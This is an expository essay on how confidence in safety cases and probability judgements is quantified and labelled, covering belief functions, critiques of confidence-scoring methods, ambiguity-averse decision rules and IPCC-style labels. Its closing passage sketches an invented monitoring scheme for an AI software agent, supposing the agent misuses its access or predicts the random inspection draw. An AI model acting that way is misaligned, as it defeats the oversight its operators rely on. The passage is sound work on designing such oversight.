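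### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

A single probability does not show whether an assessor has a lot of balanced evidence or none. She might say 50% in either case. Dempster-Shafer theory lets her distinguish these cases by assigning part of her belief to a set of possibilities without dividing it among them. For a claim in a safety case, she might assign 60% to "true", 10% to "false" and 30% to "either". Her belief in the claim is then 60%, and its plausibility, the highest her belief could rise with further evidence, is 90%.

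Subjective logic, developed by Audun Jøsang, uses the same three quantities, belief, disbelief and uncertainty, and links them to the beta distributions of Bayesian statistics. In the usual version, r successes and s failures give a belief of r/(r + s + 2), a disbelief of s/(r + s + 2) and an uncertainty of 2/(r + s + 2). Eight successes in ten trials give 67%, 17% and 17%. With the same success rate over 1,000 trials, belief is about 80%, disbelief is about 20%, and uncertainty falls to about 0.2%.

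The difficulty is combining opinions from different sources. Dempster's original rule multiplies the beliefs of independent sources, discards the combinations that contradict each other and scales up the rest. A well-known objection by the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh can be adapted to the gas alarm. One engineer is 99% sure that the sensor failed and gives 1% to the battery. Another is 99% sure that the wiring failed and also gives 1% to the battery. The battery is the only cause that both consider possible, so the rule assigns 100% to the battery. Researchers have proposed many other rules, which Bloomfield and Rushby take as a sign that nobody has settled how to apply the theory.

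### Twelve methods and their counterexamples

In the NASA report *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve methods for calculating confidence. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster-Shafer theory or a related theory, and one used weighted averages. For each method, they looked for evidence that it works, tried to reproduce its published example, and then changed the inputs to see whether the result remained plausible. They kept the original weights and formulas where possible to avoid the objection that they had misused the method.

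Graydon and Holloway found implausible results for nine of the twelve. They could not test the other three, because two came without an example they could reproduce and the third had an example that was unsuitable for variation.

In one method based on Dempster-Shafer theory, good evidence could mask bad evidence. Graydon and Holloway extended the method's example to 21 hazards. When the evidence about one of them changed from good to very bad, the score for the system's safety fell only from 0.80 to 0.77. They then merged 19 of the well-handled hazards into one, without changing the system or the evidence, and the score fell from 0.77 to 0.08. The number of hazards depends partly on how analysts choose to divide them, and that choice should not determine whether the system looks safe.

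In one method that used a Bayesian network, a factor that should have been decisive hardly changed the result. The example was a system whose developers had eliminated every hazard on their list. The method gave 90.0% confidence that the system was safe when confidence that the list was complete was 99.9%, and still gave 86.4% when it was 0.1%. (Bloomfield and Rushby quote the lower input as 0.01%, but the original gives 0.1%.) One cause is a table in the example that lets an incomplete list reduce the chance that the argument's premises are adequate by at most a fifth. The method's inventors called that table "very arbitrary".

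A third method scored a list of hazards partly by asking whether different people had written and checked it, and whether there was information about their competence. Graydon and Holloway imagined two engineers who work independently of each other, with plenty of information showing that both are incompetent. The method could rate their list as highly trustworthy.

Graydon and Holloway don't dispute the underlying mathematics. Their complaint is that hardly anyone has tested whether these methods give the right answers. Most of the papers offer one example with a plausible result. They found only two empirical studies, and neither settles the question:

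- In an experiment with 31 master's students, one method's results differed from the students' judgements by roughly one step on a five-point scale. The students differed from their own earlier answers by about as much. But the researchers used the same data to tune the method and to test it, and the students may have been wrong.
- In a survey about another method, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that it would make assessments more accurate. The experts had only seen a presentation, and had no data on whether it did.

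They also found that few of the papers explain how to use the result. A method might give 80% confidence in a system's safety but no way to decide whether that is enough to put the system into service.

Graydon and Holloway want proponents of methods for calculating confidence to test three things. People who apply a method to the same argument should get similar results. Different but equally acceptable arguments for the same system should score about the same. And systems with higher scores should have fewer accidents, which researchers could check if they collected enough old safety cases and accident records. Until these tests are done, Graydon and Holloway see no good reason to rely on such a method when deciding whether to use a critical system. They add that a number of unknown quality may be worse than a verbal judgement of unknown quality, because readers tend to trust the number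 more.

### Bloomfield and Rushby's reply

Bloomfield and Rushby answer that most of the counterexamples arise because the methods apply probabilities to arguments without first checking that the arguments are sound. In Assurance 2.0, reviewers would reject an argument that relied on a hazard list with 0.1% confidence before calculating its overall confidence. The arithmetic is also more sensitive to confidence in the list, which is a sideclaim and so multiplies the result. If confidence in the handling of the listed hazards is 90%, then 99.9% confidence in the list gives 89.9% overall, and 0.1% gives 0.09%.

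Bloomfield and Rushby have a weaker answer to the problem of dividing hazards. Two subclaims with confidences of 95% and 50% average 72.5%. If the first is split into ten, each with 95% confidence, the average of all eleven rises to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call this contrived and say that confidence in each of the smaller parts would be lower. That may be true of a test campaign split into ten, but not necessarily of ten hazards. Their own weighted sum gives a better answer, because the total stays at 72.5% if the ten parts share the original claim's weight. The assessor then has to judge the weights, and Graydon and Holloway found that the papers gave no guidance on choosing them.

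The soundness check doesn't fully prevent masking either. Suppose 19 of 20 equally weighted subclaims have 99% confidence and the last has 60%. Reviewers might accept the last as probably true, and the weighted sum would be 97%. Yet if the system is safe only when all 20 are true, confidence in its safety cannot exceed 60%. Bloomfield and Rushby say that assigning probabilities helps reviewers notice such weak subclaims. It does, but reviewers would have to look at the individual probabilities to notice this one, because the weighted sum is still 97%.

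Avoiding the known counterexamples shows that the method does not fail in some of the ways that others did. This doesn't validate the method, because it doesn't show that two teams would reach similar figures or that systems with higher figures have fewer accidents. Bloomfield and Rushby report no study of either question. Their reply also relies heavily on the soundness check, whose error rate nobody has measured. However, they claim less for the numbers than some earlier authors did. In a March 2026 revision, they recommend the method as an additional tool for comparing costs and confidence, with logic and the search for defeaters remaining the main tests.

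Researchers continue to propose new methods. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) uses subjective logic to carry opinions through an entire argument and illustrates this with a simple example. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) aims to revise confidence while the system is in use. Such updates could eventually help with validation, since they would produce confidence figures alongside a record of what the system did. But Graydon and Holloway found ten years ago that worked examples are insufficient evidence.

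### Counting the doubts that have been removed

One alternative to estimating probabilities is to count defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim. Goodenough and colleagues proposed a method in which reviewers list every defeater they can think of and resolve as many as they can. If they resolve 8 out of 10, they write the result as the Baconian probability 8|10, named after the philosopher Francis Bacon. This isn't an ordinary probability, so 8|10 doesn't mean the claim is 80% likely to be true.

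With counting, nobody needs to invent a number for each doubt, and readers can see which doubts remain. But the count gives trivial and fatal doubts equal weight, and it depends on how reviewers divide their doubts, just as the other scores depended on how analysts divided hazards. It also leaves out doubts nobody thought of. A careless team that lists two doubts and resolves both gets 2|2 and has none left to explain, while a careful team that resolves 95 out of 100 still has five.

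Researchers disagree about what resolving a doubt achieves. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) describes one view that answering an objection only restores the confidence an argument had before, and another that it increases confidence because someone looked for a flaw and dealt with it. The second view seems right when the search could have found real flaws, just as passing tests is informative only if the tests can reveal failures. Answering objections that the developers expected to answer adds little confidence.

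In Assurance 2.0, reviewers must resolve every defeater or accept it as a residual doubt. Until they do, the claim it affects counts as unsupported, and so does every claim above it. They also have to watch how residual doubts add up. For example, Bloomfield and Rushby say that ten minor warnings from a static analysis program might be acceptable, but not a hundred, when people have to review them by hand.

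### What practitioners do

Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 people who had worked on real assurance cases and asked how they judge whether a case's claims are true. The most common methods were having colleagues review the case, searching for defeaters and comparing the case with checklists. The participants preferred qualitative methods and had concerns about quantitative ones. Obstacles to using any formal method included extra work, a lack of guidance, subjective results and doubts about whether the methods can be trusted.

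The interviewers recruited people from their own professional networks, so the 19 interviews cannot show how common these views are in any industry. They also do not show that review and checklists work better than calculation. Graydon and Holloway's questions apply to those methods too: whether two review teams would reach the same verdict, and whether the systems whose cases they approve have fewer accidents.

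### Safety cases for frontier AI

Developers of frontier AI recently adopted safety cases. In 2025, Barrett and colleagues knew of no standard guidelines for judging confidence in these cases, and recommended developing them. They also recommended that people from outside the company search for defeaters, because developers have reasons to overlook flaws in their own systems.

Feakins and colleagues list confidence assessment as a characteristic feature of safety cases in older industries, and argue that AI developers have borrowed the term "safety case" without enough of the method. In one published template, the claim that an AI system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. An assessor can record doubt about an inference only if that step is written down, so doubt about a missing step does not lower the confidence score.

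Feakins and colleagues also object that AI safety cases focus on the moment of deployment and tend to present a system as safe because its developer found no problems in tests. Aircraft makers also rely on evidence of how they designed and built the aircraft. An AI safety case without that history depends heavily on clean test records, which are weak evidence about rare failures. Feakins and colleagues criticise a proposal for a separate safety case for the first stage of training, because decisions at one stage affect the others. Such stages would not be independent, so multiplying the confidence in each could give the wrong answer.

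The hardest doubts concern dangers that nobody has yet imagined. Developers can't test in advance for unknown kinds of cyberattack, so the template Barrett and colleagues studied relies on monitoring for them after deployment. Suppose reviewers doubt that the monitoring would detect a new attack within a day. To accept this as a residual doubt, they must show that it poses little risk, but they can't estimate the harm from an attack nobody can describe. Barrett and colleagues suspect that the same problem will arise for other risks from frontier AI. They suggest relying more on resilience. The developer would then argue that society could withstand an attack the monitoring missed, and the case would need evidence for that claim too.

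## Making decisions when some probabilities are only guesses

A safety case can remain in dispute for years, but a plant's owner has to use the evidence she has to decide whether to run a system. Suppose the gas plant must restart after an overhaul, and the owner can either let a new automatic controller do it now or wait until her crew can do it by hand. Using the controller would save her 1 unit of money, and a disaster would cost her 1,000. If p is the chance that the controller causes a disaster, using it is worth 1 − 1,000p on average, and waiting is worth 0. The two are equal when p is 1 in 1,000.

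An expert who knows the design guesses that p, the probability of a disaster on a restart, is 1 in 10,000. Nobody has checked his earlier guesses, so this is a stated judgement. The test team has simulated 299 restarts without a disaster, which puts an upper limit of 1% on p at 95% confidence. Using the controller is worth 0.9 if the expert's figure is right, but −9 if p is at the test team's limit.

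### Acting on the best single probability

The orthodox Bayesian answer is to settle on one probability, calculate the expected value of each option and choose the option with the higher one. If the owner accepts the expert's figure, she uses the controller.

She can account for doubts about the expert within this method. If she thinks that p must be either 1 in 10,000 or 1%, using the controller is worth more than waiting as long as her probability that p is 1% is below 9.1% after the tests. Before the tests, that probability could have been as high as 66%.

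One defence of this method is that it keeps her choices coherent. Someone who pays 60 cents for a bet that returns $1 if it rains, and 60 cents for one that returns $1 if it doesn't, spends $1.20 to get $1 back. Philosophers call a set of bets that is sure to lose money a Dutch book. A person who names one price for each bet, at which she would either buy or sell it, can avoid every Dutch book only if her prices obey the laws of probability.

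*Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making* (Hill, 2019) objects to the assumption that a person has a single price at which she would either buy or sell a bet. Suppose an urn holds 100 balls, of which at least 10 are black and at least 20 are white. A cautious person might pay up to $100,000 for a bet that wins $1 million on black, and sell the same bet for no less than $800,000. At prices in between, she does neither. Nobody can make her lose for certain, although she has named no single probability for black. The Dutch book argument therefore rules out incoherent prices but does not require the owner to adopt one value of p.

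The other defence is that she has to act on some estimate of p. Waiting is better only if p is above 1 in 1,000, so by waiting she acts as if the expert were wrong by a factor of at least ten. The philosopher John Broome makes this case for climate policy. In *Climate Change Assessments*, Bradley, Helgeson and Hill quote his advice: "Stick with expected value theory, since it is very well founded". They think, however, that policy makers may reasonably refuse to base an important decision on limited information supplemented with guesses.

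The method also gives the same answer whether the 1 in 10,000 is a guess or the result of ten million trials, which critics find hard to accept.

### Ellsberg's urn

The best-known challenge comes from Ellsberg's 1961 paper *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, which describes an urn containing 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A player chooses between bets I and II, and then between bets III and IV.

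| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Most people Ellsberg asked preferred I to II and IV to III. No probabilities fit both choices. Preferring I implies that red is more likely than black. Bets III and IV both pay on yellow, so preferring IV implies that black is more likely than red. The two choices also break the sure-thing principle, one of the axioms from which the statistician Leonard Savage derived expected utility. It says that a result that pays the same under both bets should not affect the choice between them.

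The players seem to prefer bets whose odds they know. Bet I has exactly a one-third chance of winning, and bet IV has exactly a two-thirds chance. The odds of bets II and III are not known exactly, and Ellsberg called this quality ambiguity. It depends on how much information someone has about the odds, how reliable that information is and whether it conflicts.

Ellsberg collected the answers informally, and some of the people he asked obeyed the axioms. But many who broke them, including Savage, stood by their choices after thinking about the conflict. *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* (Machina and Siniscalchi, 2013) describes such behaviour as ubiquitous in the real world. This doesn't make the behaviour rational, and Ellsberg left open whether it is.

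He did suggest a rule that produces it. The player calculates an option's expected value twice, once with her best estimate of the odds and once with the worst odds she considers reasonable. She then averages the two results, giving the first a weight ρ that reflects her confidence in the estimate. If the owner considers any p up to 1% reasonable, the weighted average for the controller is 0.9ρ − 9(1 − ρ), and the owner uses the controller if ρ is above 91%.

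For this choice, the owner behaves like a Bayesian who gives the 1% a chance of 1 − ρ. But they would disagree about the value of a side bet that pays 1,000 if the controller causes a disaster. With ρ at 90%, the Bayesian values the bet at 1.09. The owner, following Ellsberg's rule, values it at 0.09, because the worst case for this bet is a p of 0. She would thus treat a disaster as about 12 times as likely when deciding whether to use the controller as when pricing the bet.

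Ellsberg imagined a Bayesian objecting that this counts the worst case twice, since the best estimate already includes it. His cautious player replies that the estimate rests on little evidence. He would "back it if we were betting with pennies", but when the stakes are important, he also wants to know how much he could lose.

### Judging each option by its worst case

Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, gave this kind of caution its standard mathematical form. The decision maker has a set C of probability distributions instead of one. She values an option f at

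the minimum, over all P in C, of the expected utility of f under P,

and picks the option with the highest minimum. Economists call this rule maxmin expected utility.

Like Savage, Gilboa and Schmeidler derived their rule from axioms. Under the usual independence axiom, mixing two options with the same third option never changes their order. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when the third option pays a constant amount, which cannot cancel the ambiguity in a bet. They had to weaken the axiom because mixing one uncertain bet with another can cancel it. In Ellsberg's urn, for example, half a stake on black has unknown odds, and so does half a stake on yellow, but together they pay $50 whenever the ball isn't red, which has a known chance of two thirds.

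For the controller, the worst case is always the highest p in the set. If the set runs up to 1 in 100, the worst value is −9 and the owner waits. If it runs up to 1 in 2,000, the worst value is 0.5 and she goes ahead. She doesn't need to specify the set's exact limits, only whether it extends past 1 in 1,000.

### Why a confidence interval is not a set of beliefs

If we use the test team's interval, from 0 to 1%, as the set, its upper limit depends on the choice of a 95% confidence level. The same tests give a limit of 1.5% at 99% confidence, 0.77% at 90%, and 1 in 1,000 at 26%. The tests don't determine which level is right for this decision.

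The interval also treats every value inside it alike and excludes every value outside it. It includes a p of 1% and excludes 1.1%, but the evidence hardly distinguishes them, since controllers with those values would pass all 299 trials 5.0% and 3.7% of the time. It treats a p of 0 and a p of 1% alike, although a perfect controller would always pass. The interval also doesn't account for what the expert knows about the design, which might justify a narrower range, or for the chance that a simulated restart is easier than a real one, which might justify a wider range.

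Another problem is that p is a property of the controller, whereas the members of C are opinions. Someone who puts the probability of a disaster at 1% after 299 clean trials must have started with strong views, since even a person who at first thought every value of p equally likely would now put it at 1 in 301. A person who is certain that p is 1% will still be certain after a million clean trials, because Bayes' theorem does not change a belief held with certainty. If the owner includes that opinion in C and updates each member separately, no amount of testing will persuade her to use the controller.

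The owner has to judge which opinions to consider, because the evidence alone rules out very few. Hill gives the example of a million draws from an urn, half of them black. Strictly speaking, they exclude only the possibilities that all the balls are black or that none are. Similarly, 299 trials without a failure exclude only a controller that always fails. How far the owner narrows the set of opinions depends partly on how cautious she wants to be.

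### Weighting the possibilities smoothly

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, separate the belief from the caution. The decision maker gives each possible probability distribution a weight, as a Bayesian would. She calculates an option's expected utility under each one, transforms the results with an increasing function φ, and takes the weighted average:

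V = the sum of (weight of distribution i) × φ(expected utility under distribution i)

If φ is a straight line, this is ordinary expected utility. If φ bends downwards, bad results count for more than good ones. The more it bends, the more the decision-maker dislikes ambiguity.

The owner might again consider only two values of p, 1 in 10,000 and 1%. The controller is worth 0.9 at the first value and −9 at the second. One possible choice of φ(u) is −e^(−au), where a larger value of a means more aversion to ambiguity.

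| Aversion to ambiguity (a) | Highest weight on p = 1% at which she still uses the controller |
|---|---|
| 0 (Bayesian) | 9.1% |
| 0.1 | 5.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.4% |
| 1 | 0.007% |

If she gives the 1% any weight at all, a large enough a will make her wait. This illustrates Klibanoff and colleagues' observation that maxmin is the limiting case of infinite ambiguity aversion.

The model requires exact weights from people who are unsure of the probabilities. Hill asks why someone who has such weights wouldn't multiply them out. A 20% chance of a 50% chance is a 10% chance, and treating it as anything else looks like an arithmetic mistake. Marinacci's defence is that people may reasonably feel differently about randomness in the world and about their own ignorance of how it works. Hill replies that experts can be just as sure of a probability that reflects ignorance as of one that reflects randomness,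 and in that case there is no reason to treat the two differently. Experts can also be very unsure of a probability that reflects ignorance, but they can't report this because the model accepts only the weights.

### More confidence for higher stakes

Ellsberg's player was willing to bet pennies, but not a large sum, on his best estimate. Hill (2013) turned this into a rule in *Confidence and decision*: the larger the stakes, the more confidence someone needs in a probability judgement before relying on it.

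Under this rule, the expert gives several ranges for p, each inside the next, and is more confident in the wider ones. The owner decides how much confidence the stakes require, then applies maxmin or a similar rule to the range that reaches that level. An expert's ranges might look like this.

| Expert's confidence | Range for p | Worst value of using the controller |
|---|---|---|
| Low | exactly 1 in 10,000 | 0.9 |
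| Medium | up to 1 in 2,000 | 0.5 |
| High | up to 3 in 1,000 | −2 |
| Very high | up to 1% | −9 |

The owner uses the controller if medium confidence is enough for her, and waits if she wants high confidence. The expert only has to rank his judgements by how sure he is of them, which is easier than supplying the weights for the smooth model. This approach also separates his beliefs, which the ranges describe, from her caution, which the required confidence level expresses. With maxmin alone, nobody can tell whether a wide set of probabilities reflects poor evidence or a cautious owner.

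Under expected utility, or maxmin with a fixed set of probabilities, multiplying every gain and loss by the same positive number doesn't change the decision. Bradley and colleagues compare building a nuclear plant near a town with riding a bus without a ticket. Both offer a probable gain and a small, uncertain chance of a bad outcome. If their gains and losses differ only in scale, each rule gives the same answer for the plant as for the bus. Hill's rule allows someone to ride the bus on a hunch and still demand strong evidence before building the plant.

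This means it matters what counts as one decision. If the owner has 1,000 small units to restart and treats each as a separate decision with a thousandth of the stakes, low confidence may be enough every time. She would then restart all 1,000 based on a guess she would have rejected for the plant as a whole. Whoever applies the rule should therefore add up the stakes of decisions that depend on the same guess. Restarting one unit first is different, because she can see what happens before deciding about the rest.

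### Climate findings with two labels

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) labels many of its findings with a likelihood and its authors' confidence in that likelihood. Bradley and colleagues noticed that Hill's rule can use both labels.

One example is climate sensitivity, which is how much the planet would eventually warm if atmospheric carbon dioxide doubled. In its fifth assessment, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change judged with high confidence that climate sensitivity was likely (a chance of at least 66%) to be between 1.5 and 4.5°C and extremely unlikely (at most 5%) to be below 1°C. It judged with medium confidence that climate sensitivity was very unlikely (at most 10%) to exceed 6°C.

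Bradley and colleagues sort the possible probability distributions for climate sensitivity into nested sets. The distributions in the inner set agree with every finding. Those in the next set have to agree only with the high-confidence findings, so that set is wider. In their illustration, the chance of exceeding 6°C is at most 10% in the inner set and at most 20% in the wider one.

A hypothetical city could spend 1 on defences that would save it 8 if the sensitivity exceeded 6°C. At medium confidence, the probability of this is at most 10%, so the expected loss without defences is at most 0.8 and the city need not build them. At high confidence, the probability could be as high as 20% and the expected loss 1.6, so the city should build. The panel published only the medium-confidence figure for this range, so a city that required high confidence would not have found the 20% in the report.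 Bradley and colleagues invented it to show how the method works. The published findings constrain the set of probabilities at each confidence level but do not fully determine it.

Bradley and colleagues recommend that the panel answer the same question at more than one level of confidence where the evidence allows, and that policy makers say in advance which levels they need. Authors who choose a single level can appear to decide for readers how cautious to be. The safety expert at the plant could also answer at two levels, reporting that p is below 1 in 2,000 with medium confidence and below 3 in 1,000 with high confidence.

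The scheme has difficulties, some of which Bradley and colleagues point out. Nobody has established that one group's "high confidence" means the same as another's. If several findings each have high confidence, the nested sets imply high confidence in all of them together, no matter how many there are. If confidence were a probability, it would fall with each added finding, as it does in an assurance case.

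Helgeson, Bradley and Hill (2018), in *Combining probability with qualitative degree-of-certainty metrics in assessment*, developed the proposal for the panel's use. *The IPCC Uncertainty Framework* objects that the panel cannot implement the model coherently and that the results could mislead readers. Bradley, Helgeson and Hill (2025), in *Navigating confidence–precision trade-offs in assessment*, defend it as an incremental change meant to make findings more consistent and more useful for decisions. The panel has kept the two labels. Hill (2025), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Policy Making*, cites the panel's 2021 findings that climate sensitivity is likely between 2.5 and 4°C (high confidence) and very likely below 5°C (medium confidence).

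### Paralysis and changes of mind

All these alternatives depend on how somebody chooses a set or assigns weights, and critics can fairly call that arbitrary. The same criticism applies to the Bayesian's single number, because the expert's 1 in 10,000 is also a choice, and a narrower one. With a set, other people can at least see which values the owner took seriously and check whether the decision would change if she changed the set's limits.

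Paralysis is a more serious worry. One cautious rule prefers an option only if it is better under every distribution in the set. If the set runs from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 1,000, using the controller is better at one end of the range and waiting is better at the other, so the rule doesn't rank them. In practice, people then usually carry on as before. Maxmin does rank them, but it favours whichever option has the better-known risks. Ellsberg saw that his own rule would favour familiar practices over innovations, even when the familiar practice is very risky. He added that confidence in familiar risks can be self-deceptive.

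A cautious rule can favour inaction because the risks of inaction were left out. The example leaves them out by giving waiting a value of exactly 0, which makes waiting look better than it often is. If restarting by hand also carried a risk, and the owner could say only that it was at most 2%, the worst value of waiting would be −20. Under maxmin she would then use the controller, whose worst value is −9.

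Critics also argue that people who avoid ambiguity will contradict themselves over time. In Ellsberg's urn, for example, a player who follows maxmin prefers bet IV, with its known two thirds chance, to bet III, which might win only a third of the time. Suppose she will learn, before she chooses, whether the ball is yellow. Both bets win on yellow, but otherwise bet III wins on red and bet IV on black. If she learns that the ball isn't yellow, red has a chance of at least one third, while black might have no chance, so she switches to bet III.

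She can foresee that if she hears the news, she will end up with bet III whenever her choice matters, and before the draw she values that at $33. Without the news she would take bet IV, worth $67, so she would pay up to $33 not to hear it. A Bayesian would never pay to avoid free information they could ignore. In a safety decision, a rule that made the owner refuse a free test result would be seriously defective.

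The player could decide in advance to take bet IV and stick to that whatever she hears. The information then does no harm, but she has to act against her preference at the time. She could instead enlarge her set of probabilities until her earlier and later preferences agree. For this urn, the enlarged set includes a chance of one ninth for red, although she knows that a third of the balls are red. She would then prefer bet III from the start, and the rule would no longer produce the choices it was meant to explain.

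Hill answers that the Bayesian method's trouble with severe uncertainty outweighs any advantage it has in sequences of choices. A committed Bayesian won't share this judgement about which fault is worse. For the plant, the first reply seems good enough. Before the tests, the owner can write down which results would lead her to use the controller, and then run every free test.

### More tests or a better safeguard

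To bring the 95% limit on p down to the break-even point of 1 in 1,000, the test team needs 2,995 clean trials in total, or 2,696 more than it has. If the expert is right, there is a 76% chance that all 2,696 will be clean. A single failure would raise the total needed to about 4,740. If p is really 2 in 1,000, the chance of 2,696 clean trials is only 0.5%, so the tests would almost certainly expose a controller that bad.

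A Bayesian might stop much sooner. Suppose an owner gives a 98% chance to the expert's figure and 2% to a p of 1%. Using the controller now is then worth 0.70 to her, and learning the true p would add 0.18. Another 300 trials would add 0.145 if she used the controller only after a clean run. The trials help this much because she considers only two values of p, which are easy to tell apart. If she also considered a p of 2 in 1,000 plausible, 300 trials would be much less informative, because a controller with that p would pass them all 55% of the time.

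She can make p matter less instead of learning more about it. Suppose that for 0.3 she can install an independent cut-off that reduces the loss in a disaster from 1,000 to 50. Using the controller is then worth 0.7 − 50p.

| Plan | Worth if p is 1 in 10,000 | Lowest worth for any p up to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Use the controller now | 0.90 | −9 |
| Use it only after 2,696 more clean trials (cost of trials not included) | 0.69 | −0.01 |
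| Use it with the cut-off | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 |

With the cut-off, the controller is better than waiting for every p in the range, so the owner and her critics need not agree on p. Ellsberg's cautious player defended his rule on similar grounds, saying that it led him to actions whose value depended little on the uncertain odds, without giving up much if his best guess was right. Here, the cut-off gives up about 0.2 if the expert's guess is right. A Bayesian would accept that loss if she thought there was more than a 2.2% chance that p is 1%, but not if she fully trusted the expert.

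Someone who strictly follows maxmin would also choose the cut-off, and would see no point in the tests alone. Even if the trials were free, a bad controller would have a small chance of passing, so the worst-case value of relying on tests alone would be slightly below 0.

The cut-off may fail too, and the owner should not guess how often. At a p of 1%, the plan at least breaks even provided that the cut-off fails in no more than 2.1% of the emergencies in which she needs it. Showing this with 95% confidence takes 141 failure-free trials of the cut-off, compared with 2,696 more of the controller. She can then be at least 90% confident that the limits on the controller and the cut-off both hold. The team must test the cut-off under the conditions of a real emergency, because a fire that starts when the controller fails might also burn through the cut-off's cables.

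The margin is not large. Even with a cut-off that never fails, using the controller breaks even at a p of 1.4%. If the simulated restarts left out whatever makes real ones dangerous, and p is actually 5%, using the controller with the cut-off is worth −1.8.

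## Labelling assumptions, judgements and guarantees

The plant owner's choice about the controller depended on an expert's guess, a limit from 299 trials, and the belief that a simulated restart resembles a real one. Someone who reads her safety case five years later will need to know where each figure came from. Several professions have rules for disclosing this.

### Equal standing for tests and experience

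Measurement laboratories classify each uncertainty by how they estimated it, following international rules from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM). JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023) defines a Type A evaluation as the statistical analysis of a series of observations, and a Type B evaluation as one that uses any other information. The examples in *Type B evaluation of measurement uncertainty*, an entry in JCGM's vocabulary, range from a calibration certificate to limits deduced from personal experience.

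Both types of evaluation produce standard deviations, which laboratories combine with the same formula. Suppose the scatter of a voltmeter's readings gives an uncertainty of 12 microvolts (Type A), and the manufacturer's specification implies another 8.7 microvolts (Type B). If the two are independent, the combined uncertainty is √(12² + 8.7²), or about 15 microvolts. Even a machinist's rough judgement can be included. If he thinks there is an even chance that a part is between 10.07 and 10.15 mm long, and his beliefs roughly follow a normal distribution, the standard deviation is about 0.06 mm.

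The two types have equal standing because a small sample can be a worse guide than experience. A standard deviation estimated from ten readings, for example, is itself uncertain by about 24%. The letters A and B therefore indicate only the method, not quality. Laboratories are also supposed to list every component with its method so that readers can separate the total into its components. NIST, the American standards institute, suggests marking a component (A,B) if it comes from an outside source and mixes the two types in unknown proportions.

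Treating Type A and Type B evaluations as equals suits laboratories better than safety cases. In a laboratory, a Type B evaluation usually draws on fairly reliable information, and another laboratory can expose an error by measuring the same object. Nobody can check the probability of a disaster that has never happened in this way. The formula for combining uncertainties also treats each error as a small shift in the result, whereas one false assumption can make a whole safety argument worthless. And the Type B label doesn't distinguish forecasters whose past predictions have been scored from those without such a record.

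### Likelihood, confidence and pedigree

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses two labels, confidence and likelihood, and *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) gives detailed rules for choosing them. For confidence, report authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high, then combine the two ratings into one of five levels. Likelihood terms, unlike confidence levels, stand for probabilities: "likely" means 66 to 100%, and "about as likely as not" means 33 to 66%. Report authors must not use "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge.

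They also have to write what the panel calls a traceable account, which describes the evidence behind a finding and the assumptions it needs. When one finding depends on another, they rate the two separately so that readers can see how confident they are in each. For example, scientists might be very sure that the collapse of an ice sheet would flood a city but very unsure whether the ice sheet will collapse.

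A likelihood can come from statistics, climate models or a poll of experts, and readers can't tell which from the word "likely". Authors may also omit the level of confidence when it is high or very high, so readers have to know this rule to interpret a "likely" given without one.

American intelligence analysts follow a similar rulebook, Intelligence Community Directive 203. Since 2015 it has set seven bands of probability, from "almost no chance" (1 to 5%) to "almost certain" (95 to 99%). Analysts may not put a likelihood and a level of confidence in the same sentence, because readers might confuse them. They must distinguish information from assumptions and judgements, explain what follows if an assumption proves wrong and, where appropriate, name signs that would change their conclusion. The directive defines its terms differently from the climate panel, with "likely" meaning 55 to 80%.

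The philosophers of science Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz devised NUSAP, a notation that records a number's unit, spread, reliability assessment and pedigree. The pedigree is a set of scores, often from 0 to 4, for how someone produced the number, such as how directly they measured it and whether anyone validated the method. An expert's estimate of 1% would have a very different pedigree from a test team's measurement of 1%. The scores are also judgements, though, and averaging them would make a bad score hard to see among several good ones.

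### How readers understand the labels

David Budescu and colleagues (2014) tested the likelihood terms used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change on members of the public in 24 countries. People took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. Printing the numerical range beside each term brought their interpretations closer to the intended ranges and helped them tell the terms apart.

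Mastrandrea and colleagues mention evidence that readers also interpret a likelihood term differently depending on the size of the consequences. Framing matters too. A 10% chance of dying sounds worse than a 90% chance of surviving, so they advise authors to consider giving both.

These findings support putting numbers next to words, but they do not show whether readers can tell a stated judgement from a measured rate, or would act differently if they could.

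### A record for each figure

An oversight system could combine the useful parts of these schemes in one record. The version below is a synthesis. It isn't an existing standard, and nobody has tested it on readers. Each figure has six entries:

- **Kind:** assumption, stated judgement, calibrated judgement, measured rate, design probability or conditional guarantee.
- **Source:** the person, test or mechanism that produced it.
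- **Interval:** the range around it, and what that range means.
- **Conditions:** what must be true for the figure to apply.
- **Date:** when someone produced or last checked it.
- **What would show it wrong:** an observation that would make the overseer withdraw or revise it.

The interval is a confidence interval for a measured rate, but for a stated judgement it is only the range in which the person believes the value lies. A design probability needs no interval if the mechanism works. An assumption may have no number, and its field should then stay empty, because an invented 95% would look like a finding.

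In this example, which is invented, including the dates, a company lets an AI agent maintain its software. The agent performs about 10,000 actions a month, and a random number generator selects each one for inspection with a probability of 5%. Another team tested the reviewers by planting 100 harmful actions among the records they were inspecting, and the reviewers recognised 80. A security engineer guesses that an agent misusing its access would take about 50 harmful actions in a month.

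| Figure | Kind | Source | Interval | Conditions | Date | What would show it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection rate, 5% | Design probability | Random number generator | None | The agent cannot predict or influence the draw | 1 September 2026 | Fewer than 435 or more than 565 draws in 10,000 actions |
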